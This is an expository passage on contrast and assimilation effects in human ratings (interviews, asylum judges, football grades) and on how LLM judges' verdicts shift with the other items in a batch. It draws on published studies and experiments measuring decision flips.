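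The influence of the previous candidate weakened as evaluators saw more people. In the grant process, a yes vote lowered the next candidate's chance by about 10 points near the start of the sequence and by 3 points near the end. A break of an hour or more cut the effect roughly in half, and after a night it was close to zero. Neither experience from earlier workshops nor interviewer training made a difference. In early 2023 the grant program began telling evaluators about the contrast effect and how to counteract it, but this did not detectably reduce it. The estimates are precise enough to rule out that the briefing halved the effect.

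Strong candidates interviewed later also lowered a person's rating, though by less than a strong candidate interviewed just before that person. Evaluators could revise their provisional scores after the last interview, and apparently did so with all the candidates in mind.

*Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* (Bhargava and Fisman, 2014) found a similar pattern in speed dating. The more attractive a participant's previous partner was, the less likely the participant was to say yes to the next one. Only recent partners mattered, and nearly all of the effect came from men. The effect was strongest for moderately attractive partners and weakened somewhat as participants gained experience.

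### Contrast, the gambler's fallacy and quotas

A rater can alternate between yes and no without comparing the candidates. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found this pattern in three groups of professionals and attributed it mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that random sequences rarely contain streaks. A rater who holds this belief expects a weaker case after a strong one.

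One group was 357 US asylum judges, who made 150,357 decisions. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random. Across the full sample, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The effect reached 3.3 points in samples that excluded judges who almost always decide the same way. With an effect that large, the order of the cases alone reversed about 2% of decisions.

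Chicago Booth Review's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* describes an experiment in India in which 188 loan officers, with an average of ten years in banking, reviewed files in random order. When they earned a small payment for every approval, regardless of the loan's quality, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file if they had approved the previous one. The effect was much weaker when their pay depended more strongly on accuracy.

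Baseball umpires have the clearest standard, since the rules define the strike zone and cameras record where each pitch went. In a sample of 1.5 million pitches (Chicago Booth Review, *CBR Briefing #46*), umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, comparing pitches in the same location. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the zone, where the call is hardest.

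The main explanations for such results predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Why a strong case hurts the next one | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The next case looks worse by comparison | The previous case's quality matters even among cases with the same verdict |
| Gambler's fallacy | The rater expects good and bad cases to alternate | Two yes decisions in a row have more effect than one |
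| Quota | The rater has fewer yes decisions left | The number of recent yes decisions matters, but their order does not |
| Learning | The rater raises the standard | Earlier cases count equally, and experienced raters react less |

None of these judges, loan officers, umpires or interviewers had an official quota, and an informal one doesn't explain the results well. When Chen and colleagues held the number of recent approvals fixed, the latest decision still mattered more than earlier ones. Informal targets may still operate alongside contrast. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite an earlier study by Simonsohn and Gino of about 9,000 MBA interviews by 31 interviewers. Applicants had a worse chance when the interviewer had admitted a larger share of the others that day, which Simonsohn and Gino attributed to interviewers aiming for a certain number of admissions per day. Radbruch and Schiprowski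 accept that such a target, or learning, could explain why the average quality of the other candidates matters, but neither easily explains the additional influence of the previous candidate.

Contrast is harder to distinguish from the gambler's fallacy, and the two largest sets of evidence conflict. Chen and colleagues found stronger effects after two identical decisions in a row. Once they accounted for the previous decision, the measured quality of the previous case no longer affected the decisions of asylum judges or loan officers. Both results support the gambler's fallacy, but measurement error could have hidden an effect of quality. Chen and colleagues do not rule out contrast.

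In the interviews, by contrast, streaks made no difference, while the previous candidate's quality mattered even after Radbruch and Schiprowski accounted for the verdict on that candidate. The consulting company scored cognitive and non-cognitive skills separately. Strong cognitive skills in the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's cognitive score almost three times as much as strong non-cognitive skills did. An evaluator who simply expected a weaker person next would have no reason to react differently to the two kinds of skill. The corresponding difference for non-cognitive scores was smaller and could be due to chance.

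Stock prices provide a better test because they reflect what investors expect before the news arrives. Hartzmark and Shue (2018), in *A Tough Act to Follow*, examined 75,897 earnings announcements by US-listed firms between 1984 and 2013. They measured each surprise as the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. The market reacted less favorably to the same surprise if large firms had announced good surprises the day before. The return was 0.55 percentage points lower when the previous day's surprises were in the best tenth than when they were in the worst tenth.

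If investors had expected good news to alternate with bad, they would have marked down the next day's firms in advance. Prices did not move this way until those firms published their own figures, so the error arose in how investors perceived the news. This timing also makes it unlikely that the earlier announcements contained useful information about the later firms. Hartzmark and Shue found that the difference in returns disappeared within 50 trading days, as it would if the market had made a mistake and then corrected it. Researchers who study raters can seldom check their results this way, because nobody later learns the true quality of an interview or an essay.

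### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he set out in *Category Judgment* (1965), offers a formula for how far a rating should shift. It assumes that people do two things when they rate on a scale with limited grades. They stretch the scale to fit the worst and best items they have in mind, and they try to use all the grades about equally often. A judgment is a compromise between the item's position in the range and its position in the ranking:

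$$J = w\,\frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{r-1}{N-1}.$$

Here $q$ is the item's quality, $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest qualities in the set, and $r$ is the item's rank among the $N$ items, counting from the worst. The weight $w$ sets the balance between range and rank. $J$ runs from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, so on a scale from 1 to 5 the grade is $1 + 4J$.

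Suppose $w = 0.5$ and a target of quality 6 has peers of quality 2, 3, 4 and 7. The range runs from 2 to 7, and the target is $4/5 = 0.8$ of the way up. It ranks fourth of five from the bottom, so its rank position is $3/4 = 0.75$. The average is 0.775 and the grade is 4.1.

Now give the same target peers of quality 5, 8, 9 and 10. It is only $1/5 = 0.2$ of the way from 5 to 10, and its rank position is $1/4 = 0.25$. The average is 0.225 and the grade is 1.9. Grades for all the items, with the target in bold, are:

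| | Worst | | | | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak batch, quality | 2 | 3 | 4 | **6** | 7 | 4.4 |
| Weak batch, grade | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | **4.1** | 5.0 | 2.96 |
| Strong batch, quality | 5 | **6** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Strong batch, grade | 1.0 | **1.9** | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 3.04 |

The grades rank items correctly within each batch but not across batches. An item of quality 4 in the weak batch gets 2.8, while an item of quality 6 in the strong batch gets 1.9. The average grade is almost the same in both batches, although their average quality differs by more than three points.

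The target's grade falls by 2.2 points, more than the benchmark could justify. If quality runs from 1 to 10, the rise in the peers' average from 4 to 8 equals only about 1.8 points on the five-point scale, and the justified fall is smaller than that.

In this theory, the grade depends on the target's rank and its position within the batch's range, not on the peers' average. If the best item in the weak batch improves from 7 to 10, the target keeps its rank but is only halfway up the range, so its grade drops from 4.1 to 3.5. This resembles the extra penalty for having a star colleague. If the items of quality 8 and 9 in the strong batch both fall to 7, the peers' average drops, but the target still gets 1.9 because neither the range nor its rank has changed.

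Most raters have information beyond the items in front of them. If they use fixed endpoints of 1 and 10, perhaps because the instructions describe what the lowest and highest grades mean, the target's range position is $5/9$ in both batches and only its rank changes. Its rating is then 3.6 in the weak batch and 2.6 in the strong one. Cassar and Ko's students, who could remember years of other teachers, shifted their ratings much less. Their ratings fell by 0.2 for each point of peer quality, so the same rise in peer quality would have lowered a rating by less than 0.4.

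The formula doesn't depend on the order of the items, so it can't explain why the previous candidate matters most in interviews. Radbruch and Schiprowski explain this with a model of memory. Their evaluator compares each candidate with a remembered norm, which is an average of earlier candidates that gives more weight to recent and similar ones. The evaluator starts from the candidate's perceived quality and moves the rating away from the norm by a fraction of the gap between the two. The fraction grows with the gap. If it is one quarter, a candidate with a perceived quality of 6 would be rated 5.5 against a norm of 8.

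In this model, memories compete. Radbruch and Schiprowski tested this by comparing evaluators who had last seen an earlier candidate 45 to 90 minutes before. That candidate had more influence if the evaluator had seen nobody else since. The previous candidate also mattered most when they were more similar to the current candidate than the one before them was. In a simulation, scheduling interviews so that similar candidates did not follow each other reduced the alternation in votes by about 40%.

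### Why comparison can still improve ratings

Supervisors who rate each employee on an absolute scale often give nearly everyone a high mark, so their ratings do little to show who did better work. Having supervisors compare employees with each other spreads the ratings out and can make them more accurate. Heneman (1986), in *The Relationship Between Supervisory Ratings and Results-Oriented Measures of Performance*, pooled earlier studies and found that comparative ratings agreed more closely with measurable results, such as sales or output. Wagner and Goffin (1997) tested both formats in *Differences in Accuracy of Absolute and Comparative Performance Appraisal Methods* and also found an advantage for comparison. Goffin and Olson (2011) reviewed this literature in *Is It All Relative?* and argued that people naturally judge by comparison, so rating formats should use it.

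The strong batch in the table shows that this is consistent with the evidence for contrast. A rater who measures quality perfectly, converts it to the five-point scale with fixed endpoints and rounds to whole numbers gives the five items 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, with two ties. A rater who follows the range-frequency formula and rounds gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no ties. The second set of grades is better for picking the best of the five items, but the first is better for judging whether the worst is acceptable, since a 1 poorly describes an item of quality 5, which gets a 3 on the fixed scale.

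Comparison therefore helps most when the same rater sees everyone competing for the same reward, and much less when an organization pools ratings from groups of different strength, as DataMaster does with its batches.

The evidence for contrast has its own weaknesses. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context Effects in Performance Appraisal*, criticized the methods of the laboratory studies. Many of these experiments show volunteers some very good or very bad performances and then an average one, a sharper change than most supervisors see at work. The field studies avoid this problem because they use real differences between people and decisions with real consequences. Their weakness is how they measure quality. In the interviews, the measure came from other evaluators, who were also fallible, although Radbruch and Schiprowski obtained similar results with several other measures, including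 predictions from candidates' grades and background.

### What to expect from a judge with a strong batch

If an LLM judge behaves like these raters, the Moon answer will get a lower grade in a strong batch than in a weak one. The drop should be larger if the peers answer the same question, and larger still if one of them is outstanding or a strong answer comes directly before the Moon answer. Answers after it could matter too, since the judge has read them. Strong peers should distort the ranking within the batch much less than the grades.

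Precise criteria should make the drop smaller, but the umpires' results suggest that some of it would remain, mostly for borderline answers. Under pass-or-fail grading, a clearly correct answer should pass regardless of its peers, but a nearly correct one could pass among weak peers and fail among strong ones.

The prediction is less certain if the judge has already graded other answers in the batch. An article in The Conversation about dating apps describes experiments in which people rated the attractiveness of faces. When participants looked at the previous face without rating it, their next rating showed contrast. In another experiment, they judged every face as attractive or unattractive, and their judgments showed assimilation. A judge that writes grades one after another both reads strong answers and gives them high marks, so the two effects could work against each other.

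A simple check is to compare the average grades of whole batches. A judge that follows the range-frequency formula gives the weak and strong batches in the table almost the same average, 2.96 and 3.04. A judge with a fixed standard would give them averages of 2.5 and 3.9.

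## Human raters who mark up people with strong teammates

Raters give higher marks to people whose teammates succeed, even if those people did nothing to contribute. This effect, called assimilation, is the opposite of what the evidence shows for professors and job candidates, who do their work separately. A strong peer adds nothing to the result that the rater is judging in their case, whereas teammates share a result.

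The most detailed evidence comes from football. Brox and Lechner (2024), in *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations*, studied ten seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top men's league. Each of their 58,968 observations covers one outfield player in one match that he started. They looked at two evaluations of him. The first was the manager's decision whether to start him again in the next match, which managers did 78% of the time. The second was his grade in *Kicker*, a sports magazine in which two journalists jointly grade every player who played at least 30 minutes. *Kicker* grades run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), but Brox and Lechner reversed the scale so that higher is better.

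### The same chances, different numbers of goals

A player deserves some credit for his teammates' goals, since he may have won the ball or made the pass. To separate his part from theirs, Brox and Lechner used *expected goals*, a standard measure of how good a scoring chance is. For each shot, a machine-learning model trained on nearly a million earlier shots estimates the probability of a goal, so a chance worth 0.1 leads to a goal one time in ten. The model uses more than 20 factors, including the distance and angle to the goal, the positions of the goalkeeper and defenders, and the kind of pass that led to the shot, but not how good the shooter is.

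Suppose a player's teammates take five shots with expected-goals values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2. If the shots are independent, the teammates score nothing 24% of the time and at least two goals 35% of the time. The player may have done the same work in both cases. The difference comes from the shooters' finishing, the opposing goalkeeper and luck, none of which he controls.

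Brox and Lechner therefore compared players whose teammates had equally good chances but scored different numbers of goals. They also adjusted for the player's own quality, the strength of both teams and the circumstances of the match. The table shows how much better a player's evaluations were when his teammates scored at least two goals instead of none, with the effect of his own goals for scale:

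| Comparison | Chance of starting the next match | Journalists' grade |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates' goals, no adjustment | +4.7 points | +0.72 |
| Teammates' goals, equal chances and similar circumstances | +3.3 points | +0.33 |
| Player's own goals, equal chances and similar circumstances | +10.0 points | +1.97 |

More than half of the raw difference in grades disappears after the adjustments, because good players have good teammates and good teams create better chances. The remaining third of a point is still considerable, since the standard deviation of grades is about 0.9. Teammates' finishing counted a third as much as the player's own in the manager's decision.

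The journalists' grades are better evidence of misjudgment than the managers' decisions, because a manager may keep a winning line-up together without believing that each member played well. This explanation fits the finding that a first goal by teammates had almost no effect on the manager's decision, while a second made a clear difference. Journalists don't choose the line-up, and they gave higher grades after the first goal as well as the second.

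A player's evaluations improved substantially when his teammates scored more than their chances warranted, but hardly suffered when they scored less. Journalists gave the lowest grades to players whose teammates fell slightly short of expectations, and were milder when the teammates fell far short. Brox and Lechner suggest that this is because journalists can easily trace a glaring miss to the teammate who missed.

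Managers reacted most strongly when a player was new or less skilled. The effect was about 4 percentage points for players who had just joined the club and 2 points for those who had been there a long time, and only stars seemed unaffected. Brox and Lechner think managers know less about newcomers or trust them less. The effect also depends on the fact that starting a player is a yes-or-no decision. A star will play next week anyway, but a slightly better opinion of a borderline player can save his place.

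The journalists' grades, which have no such threshold, support this second reading. The effect of teammates' goals on these grades showed no relation to the player's skill or time at the club. It depended more on position and was larger for strikers than for defenders. Teammates' goals added 0.18 to the grade in the least affected group, mainly defenders, and 0.51 in the most affected group, mainly attackers.

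These effects may accumulate over a career. Brox and Lechner compared each player's estimated market value across seasons and found it was about €75,000 higher after a season in which his teammates scored one more goal from the same chances. Ten such goals correspond to almost a fifth of the average player's value in 2010. This is only an association over whole seasons, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of matches.

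### Did the player simply play better?

Good colleagues can make someone work better, and a rater who then gives a higher grade is right. Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at work*, found such a productivity spillover among supermarket cashiers. According to an earlier version of the study (Mas and Moretti, 2006), they measured how many items each cashier scanned per second over two years, and how this changed from one ten-minute interval to the next as colleagues started and finished their shifts. When the other cashiers on duty were 10% faster by nature, a cashier worked 1.7% faster, and slow cashiers gained the most.

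Mas and Moretti attributed the effect to social pressure rather than inspiration because the cashiers responded to colleagues who could see them, not to colleagues they could see. The cashiers actually scanned faster, so the improvement would exist even if nobody graded them.

Football players could benefit from their teammates in a similar way. A good shooter may also be a good passer who makes everyone else's job easier, and a goal may lift the whole team for the rest of the match. Brox and Lechner tested these possibilities by adding further controls:

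- They adjusted for the teammates' skill in six areas, including passing and dribbling, which seem the most likely to help others. The effect on starting the next match was 3.2 percentage points instead of 3.3, and the effect on grades was 0.30 instead of 0.33.
- They adjusted for a long list of the player's own statistics in the match, such as completed passes, tackles and lost balls. The effects were 3.5 points and 0.34.
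- In a simpler statistical model, they compared each player only with himself in the same season. This barely changed the estimates.

A pass counts as an assist only if the teammate scores, so a player whose teammates finish well gets more assists from the same passes. The effect of strong teammates on ratings did not shrink when Brox and Lechner held assists fixed, which suggests that journalists were not merely counting assists.

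A spillover in evaluation is a more plausible explanation for most of the effect on grades than better play. These statistics may miss some improvement, such as better positioning after a goal when the player doesn't touch the ball. But the expected-goals model already reflects much of his contribution to the chances themselves, and any remaining improvement would have to be obvious to journalists without showing up in any of these statistics.

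### Credit for luck

Raters also give people too much credit for their own luck. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge an action by its result, even when chance decided it. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied shots that hit the frame of the goal, where a tiny difference decides whether the ball bounces in or out. There were more than 13,000 such shots, according to *Skill vs luck*, an article about the study in The Conversation.

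Gauriot and Page compared shots that went in with shots from similar places that stayed out. According to a university summary (UTS, 2019), the two groups of players performed equally well on average, but the lucky scorers got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The benefit was especially large when the goal was critical to the result or the player was not yet established. By Holmström's principle, whether the ball bounced in should not count, because it adds no information about the player beyond the shot itself.

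*Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance* (Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura, 2019) examined matches that ended in a penalty shoot-out, which takes place after play has finished. Earlier research suggests that the winner of a shoot-out did not play better during the match. In a sample of 1,157 players from 43 matches, reporters nevertheless rated players on the winning side higher. Kausel and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding everyone who took part in the shoot-out. The remaining players had only watched, unlike the lucky players in the previous study, who had taken the shot themselves.

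The shoot-outs connect outcome bias with credit for teammates' success, because everyone on a team with a single result can benefit from the same piece of luck. Laboratory experiments in Hong and Henrich's *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026) also suggest that the mistake is general, since people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

It is less clear whether teammates' failures affect a player's ratings as much as their successes do. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches overreacted to the losses, marking players down sharply and replacing three times as many as after wins. Brox and Lechner, however, found that poor finishing by teammates did little harm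 to a player's ratings. The two results may be compatible, since it is obvious who missed a chance but often unclear who caused a narrow defeat. If so, raters blame players for a team's failure when they cannot tell who was at fault.

### How much credit does a shared result justify?

Some assimilation is rational when a rater cannot see who did what. Suppose two AI agents each write half of a report. The qualities of their halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$, vary independently around the same mean with variance $V_q$. The quality of the report is the average, $T = (q_1 + q_2)/2$.

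A judge that knows only the quality of the whole report can't tell the agents apart, so its best estimate of each contribution is $T$. If the target contributes a 6 and its teammate a 4, the target gets a 5. If the teammate contributes an 8, the target gets a 7 for the same work.

Usually the judge also has a direct but imperfect impression of the target's contribution, $x = q_1 + e$, where the noise $e$ has variance $V_e$. With normal distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average of this impression and the report's quality:

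$$\hat{q}_1 = \frac{V_q}{V_q + 2V_e}\,x + \frac{2V_e}{V_q + 2V_e}\,T.$$

If the two variances are equal, the impression has a weight of one third and the report two thirds. With an impression of 6, the target gets 5.33 beside the weak teammate and 6.67 beside the strong one. In general, the grade should rise by $V_e/(V_q + 2V_e)$ for each additional point of the teammate's quality. The increase is close to one half when the judge can hardly see the target's contribution, and zero when it sees the contribution perfectly.

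Knowing the teammate's contribution also helps. If the report is worth 7 and the judge knows that the teammate's half is worth 8, the target's half must be worth 6. If the teammate's half were worth 4, the target's half would be worth 10. For a given result, then, the target deserves less credit when the teammate is better. Unlike contrast, this corrects for the teammate's share of the work, so a contribution of 6 still gets a 6 whoever the teammate is.

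The calculation partly defends the *Kicker* journalists. They can't watch every player all the time, so they may have had some reason to take a goal as a sign that the players who prepared it did well, even though Brox and Lechner's checks indicate that those players had not performed better. Two findings don't fit this defense. The formula works equally in both directions, so bad finishing by teammates should have hurt a player about as much as good finishing helped him. And if the winner of a shoot-out did not play better during the match, the result gave the reporters Kausel and colleagues studied no reason to raise anyone's rating.

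### What could decide the direction

Strong peers hurt the professors in Cassar and Ko's study but helped the footballers in Brox and Lechner's. The most obvious difference is that the footballers had a joint product, the team's result. A rater who starts from that result and divides the credit will tend to give every member a share.

A joint product doesn't rule out contrast. *Kicker*'s journalists grade the members of a team after the same match, so an ordinary performance could look worse beside a brilliant one. The study measured only the net effect, so some contrast may have been present but smaller than assimilation.

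Assimilation should also depend on how well the rater can see individual contributions. Ferguson found more outcome bias in evaluations that relied on less complete objective measures. The mild grades after glaring misses are consistent with this, since everyone could see who was responsible. But visibility probably reduces assimilation without removing it, because teammates' goals still affected grades in the Bundesliga, where cameras and statisticians follow every move. Brox and Lechner expect larger effects in ordinary workplaces, where supervisors see less, but they did not test this.

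The direction of the effect may also depend on the comparison the rater has in mind. A shared outcome, such as winning a shoot-out, encourages raters to judge everyone involved alike, whereas raters choosing among people side by side judge each person against the others. A footballer could therefore gain from having a brilliant teammate when journalists grade the match, but lose out when the club picks its player of the season.

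No study here varies these conditions one at a time. The professors had separate products and no shared outcome, and students saw each professor's teaching directly. The footballers had a joint product and a shared outcome, though their work was also fairly visible. The raters differed too, and a strong peer meant a colleague with high ratings for the professors but a teammate who had finished well in one match for the footballers. The joint product and shared outcome are the most likely reasons for the opposite results, but the evidence can't separate their effects.

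### Predictions for AI grading

The following predictions are inferences from how people rate each other. None of the studies of professors, interviews or football tested an LLM judge.

| What the judge grades | Expected effect of strong peers on the target's grade |
|---|---|
| Rival answers to one question | Lower, because each answer is a standard for the others |
| Answers to unrelated questions | Slightly lower or unchanged, because the answers are harder to compare |
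| Agents' contributions to one product, with little record of who did what | Higher, and partly justified |
| The same contributions, with a clear record | Higher by less, and harder to justify |
| Agents whose team succeeded by chance | Higher, and unjustified if the judge knows that it was chance |

An experimenter could use the Moon answer to test the most important of these predictions. The experimenter would give a judge the answer together with three strong texts about the Moon's orbit, surface and origin. One version of the prompt would present the four texts as separate entries by competing agents, and the other would present them as sections of one encyclopedia page that the agents wrote as a team. The judge would grade each text separately in both versions. If the human pattern carries over, replacing the strong texts with weak ones should raise the Moon answer's grade in the first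 version and lower it in the second.

In this test, the Moon answer's text stays the same, so any shift in its grade comes from the evaluation. Agents that work together can also change each other's output, as the cashiers did. An agent that receives accurate notes from a teammate may give the right length for the Moon's cycle, and its section then deserves a higher grade. Comparing the grades of agents in strong and weak teams would mix this real improvement with undeserved credit. An experimenter can separate the two by saving the section written with good notes and grading that same text beside both strong and weak sections.

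Predictions about failure are less certain because the football studies disagree. If raters blame the whole team mainly when they can't tell who was at fault, a false statement in a teammate's signed section should lower the target's grade only slightly. But if a page fails as a whole and no one author is clearly at fault, perhaps because its sections don't fit together, all its authors should get lower grades.

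## How much an LLM's verdict depends on the rest of the batch

If LLM judges resemble human raters, their grades should change with the quality of the peer answers. The first question is how much a verdict depends on the rest of the batch, and the second is whether strong peers raise or lower grades.

LLM judges are normally decoder-only models, which write one token at a time and calculate each token from everything before it. In a typical batch prompt, where all the answers come before the grades, this includes every answer and every grade the model has already written. If $x$ stands for all the texts and $y_t$ for the grade in position $t$, the probability of a whole row of $k$ grades is

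$$p(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The scores in a batch are separable only if each one depends solely on the text of its own answer, and nothing in the architecture enforces this. A model may learn in training to ignore the other answers. An instruction to grade each answer on its own may also help, but the model processes it as more input alongside the other answers, so it can't guarantee separate grading.

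A peer can affect the target in two ways, which Xie and Alanwar call the *text channel* and the *verdict channel*. A small essay in third place can change the Moon answer's grade because the model has read the essay (the text channel) or because it has just given the essay a 9 (the verdict channel). Peers that come after the target can affect it only through the text channel, since the verdict channel includes only earlier grades. The distinction matters because the two channels may have opposite effects, as looking and judging did when people rated faces. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied an effect similar to the verdict channel, in which a score from an earlier evaluation of the same item stays in the context and anchors the new score.

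### Putting the same items into new batches

Xie and Alanwar measured the total effect on three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the first, models rated the harm in social-media comments on five levels and flagged any comment at the third level or higher, which covers insults and harassment aimed at a person. In the second, they graded students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer, and only a fully correct answer passed. In the third, they guessed a customer's star rating from the review text, with four stars as the threshold.

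Each model graded every item alone and in three random partitions of the 2,000 items into 80 batches of 25. The models always wrote the most likely token, so random sampling could not change a grade. But almost any change to a prompt alters some decisions, so for comparison Xie and Alanwar had one partition graded again with different item labels ("m0" instead of "c0"), with reworded instructions, and with the prompts run one at a time, each in a separate run. The last of these shows the effect of rounding errors in the hardware.

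The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed when the items went into new random batches. The number in brackets is the largest change from any of the three comparison runs.

| Model | Harm | Short answers | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
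| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 (3.8) | 9.1 (2.8) | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 (5.5) | 10.3 (4.7) | not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 (2.6) | 5.9 (1.8) | not tested |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 (3.2) | 10.6 (4.3) | not tested |

On the harm and short-answer tasks, new batches changed about one decision in seven for the five smaller models and one in ten for the four larger ones. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the share of changed decisions was at least four percentage points higher than in the comparison runs. Larger Gemma models were considerably more stable than smaller ones, but on harm Qwen3-32B was hardly more stable than Qwen3-8B. The short-answer prompt told the models to grade each answer on its own and the harm prompt did not, yet the rates were similar, so that instruction is not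 enough to make the grades independent of the rest of the batch.

Star ratings are an exception because the rest of the batch changed the grades but few of the decisions. New batches changed the written rating of 16–21% of the reviews, but about four fifths of these changes were between neighboring ratings on the same side of the threshold. The task is also easy, because most reviews make plain whether the customer was satisfied. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar decided to call the effect general only if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least two points above the comparison runs. All five smaller models met this standard on short answers and none did on stars, so Xie and Alanwar limit their claim to judgments with real ambiguity.

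A judge's confidence only partly predicts which decisions are stable. On harm and short answers, items graded with low confidence on their own (a probability of passing between 10% and 90%) flipped 14–38% of the time, but items graded with high confidence still flipped 6–21% of the time. Using smaller batches only partly reduced the problem. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from the model's single-item decisions, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

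Some of the difference between batched and single grading was systematic. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments when it graded them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite fell from 59% to 43%. Such shifts can affect groups of people differently depending on the model. In an earlier sample of 2,000 comments, batching lowered the share of comments about race that Gemma-4-E4B flagged from 58% to 35%, but raised GLM-4-9B's share from 49% to 55%.

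However, the verdict on an item judged alone isn't necessarily right. Xie and Alanwar also took each item's majority verdict from fifteen random batches, and this still differed from the single-item verdict for 8–18% of the items. Where the two differed, the majority verdict agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

### Small shifts, many flips

Even small shifts in the scores from batch to batch can change this many decisions. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a threshold model, in which an item passes if its underlying score is above a cutoff. Part of that score is fixed for each item, and the rest depends on the batch. Let $D$ be the batch's share of the total variance, which they call the latent dissimilarity between two random partitions. If the total variance is 1, the difference between an item's scores in two random batches has variance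 $2D$.

A decision flips when the cutoff lies between those two scores. For small $D$, the probability of this is the density of scores at the cutoff times the average distance between the two scores. When the scores are normally distributed and the cutoff is at the median, the density is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average distance is $\sqrt{2D}\,\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The flip rate is therefore

$$F \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \sqrt{2D}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}.$$

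If the batch contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip. On a ten-point scale where grades have a standard deviation of 2, that means the batch typically moves a score by only 0.2 points. If the batch contributes 10%, 14.4% of decisions flip, according to the exact version of the formula. Because the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the batch's share of the variance, halving the flips requires removing about three quarters of the batch's variance.

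By this measure, the batch contributed 6–24% of the variance on harm and short answers for the smaller LLMs, and less than 1% on stars. Xie and Alanwar calculated these shares from the flips, so the match between the two is not evidence for the threshold model. Its predictions of other patterns are a better test. Across six batches per item, 24–50% of the items, depending on the LLM and task, did not get the same decision every time, and the threshold model predicted this share with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. It does less well when the cutoff moves. On harm, the estimate of $D$ differs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 between cutoffs, although a single underlying score should give the same value at each.

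Accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change. Suppose a judge gets 30 of 100 answers wrong in one set of batches and 30 wrong in another, but only 22 of the errors are the same. The accuracy is 70% both times, yet 16 decisions have changed, eight from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. In general,

$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB},$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two error rates and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong both times. With an error rate of 30%, equal accuracy is compatible with any flip rate from zero to 60%.

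Measures of ranking are also insensitive. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random positive item, such as a harmful comment, above a random negative one. For the smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Under the threshold model, the loss of AUROC is roughly proportional to $D$, whereas flips grow with the square root of $D$. If the batch contributes a tenth of the variance among harmful comments and a tenth among harmless ones, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.79. For the four larger models, AUROC on harm rose in batches, partly because these models had given many comments the same level when grading them one at a time. A developer who checked only AUROC would have approved batching, although new batches changed 8–15% of those models' decisions.

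The flips and the small losses of accuracy that Pipal and colleagues found in large batches can both be true. They shuffled their tweets once, kept that order for every batch size and compared accuracy, so their results don't show how many individual labels would change in other batches. They point out that the loss is smaller than the disagreement between human coders. That is a good argument for using large batches to estimate the overall share of tweets on a topic, but not for using them to grade a student whose answer passes in one batch and fails in another.

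### Order, position and membership

A new random batch changes the target's peers, their order and the target's own position all at once. Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing some and keeping others. The figures here are for Qwen3-8B on harm, averaged over the three partitions:

| Change | What stays the same for the target | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Other items in a new order | Position and peers | 9.3% |
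| Whole batch in a new order | Peers | 12.8% |
| New peers | Position | 13.0% |
| New random batch | Nothing | 14.9% |

Shuffling the same 25 comments changed almost as many decisions as drawing new ones. The difference, 2.1 points, is how much the choice of peers adds, averaged over all orders and positions. This *membership* effect accounts for 14% of the flips but about 25% of $D$, because flips grow more slowly than the variance.

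Across the five smaller models, the order of the peers accounted for 42–69% of $D$ on harm and short answers, and the target's position for 9–32%. The first estimates of membership's share were imprecise, ranging from 1% to 25%. Xie and Alanwar then graded each batch from two partitions in nine orders, which narrowed the range to 11–22%. The effect of membership was clearly above zero for every model on both tasks.

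The measure chosen in advance gave a higher figure for membership, 22–44%, because it gave too much weight to the first position. Reordering the other items changed only 4% of decisions for items in first place, compared with 10–12% at the other positions tested. That fits how the model works, since it reads the first item before any of the others and also grades it first.

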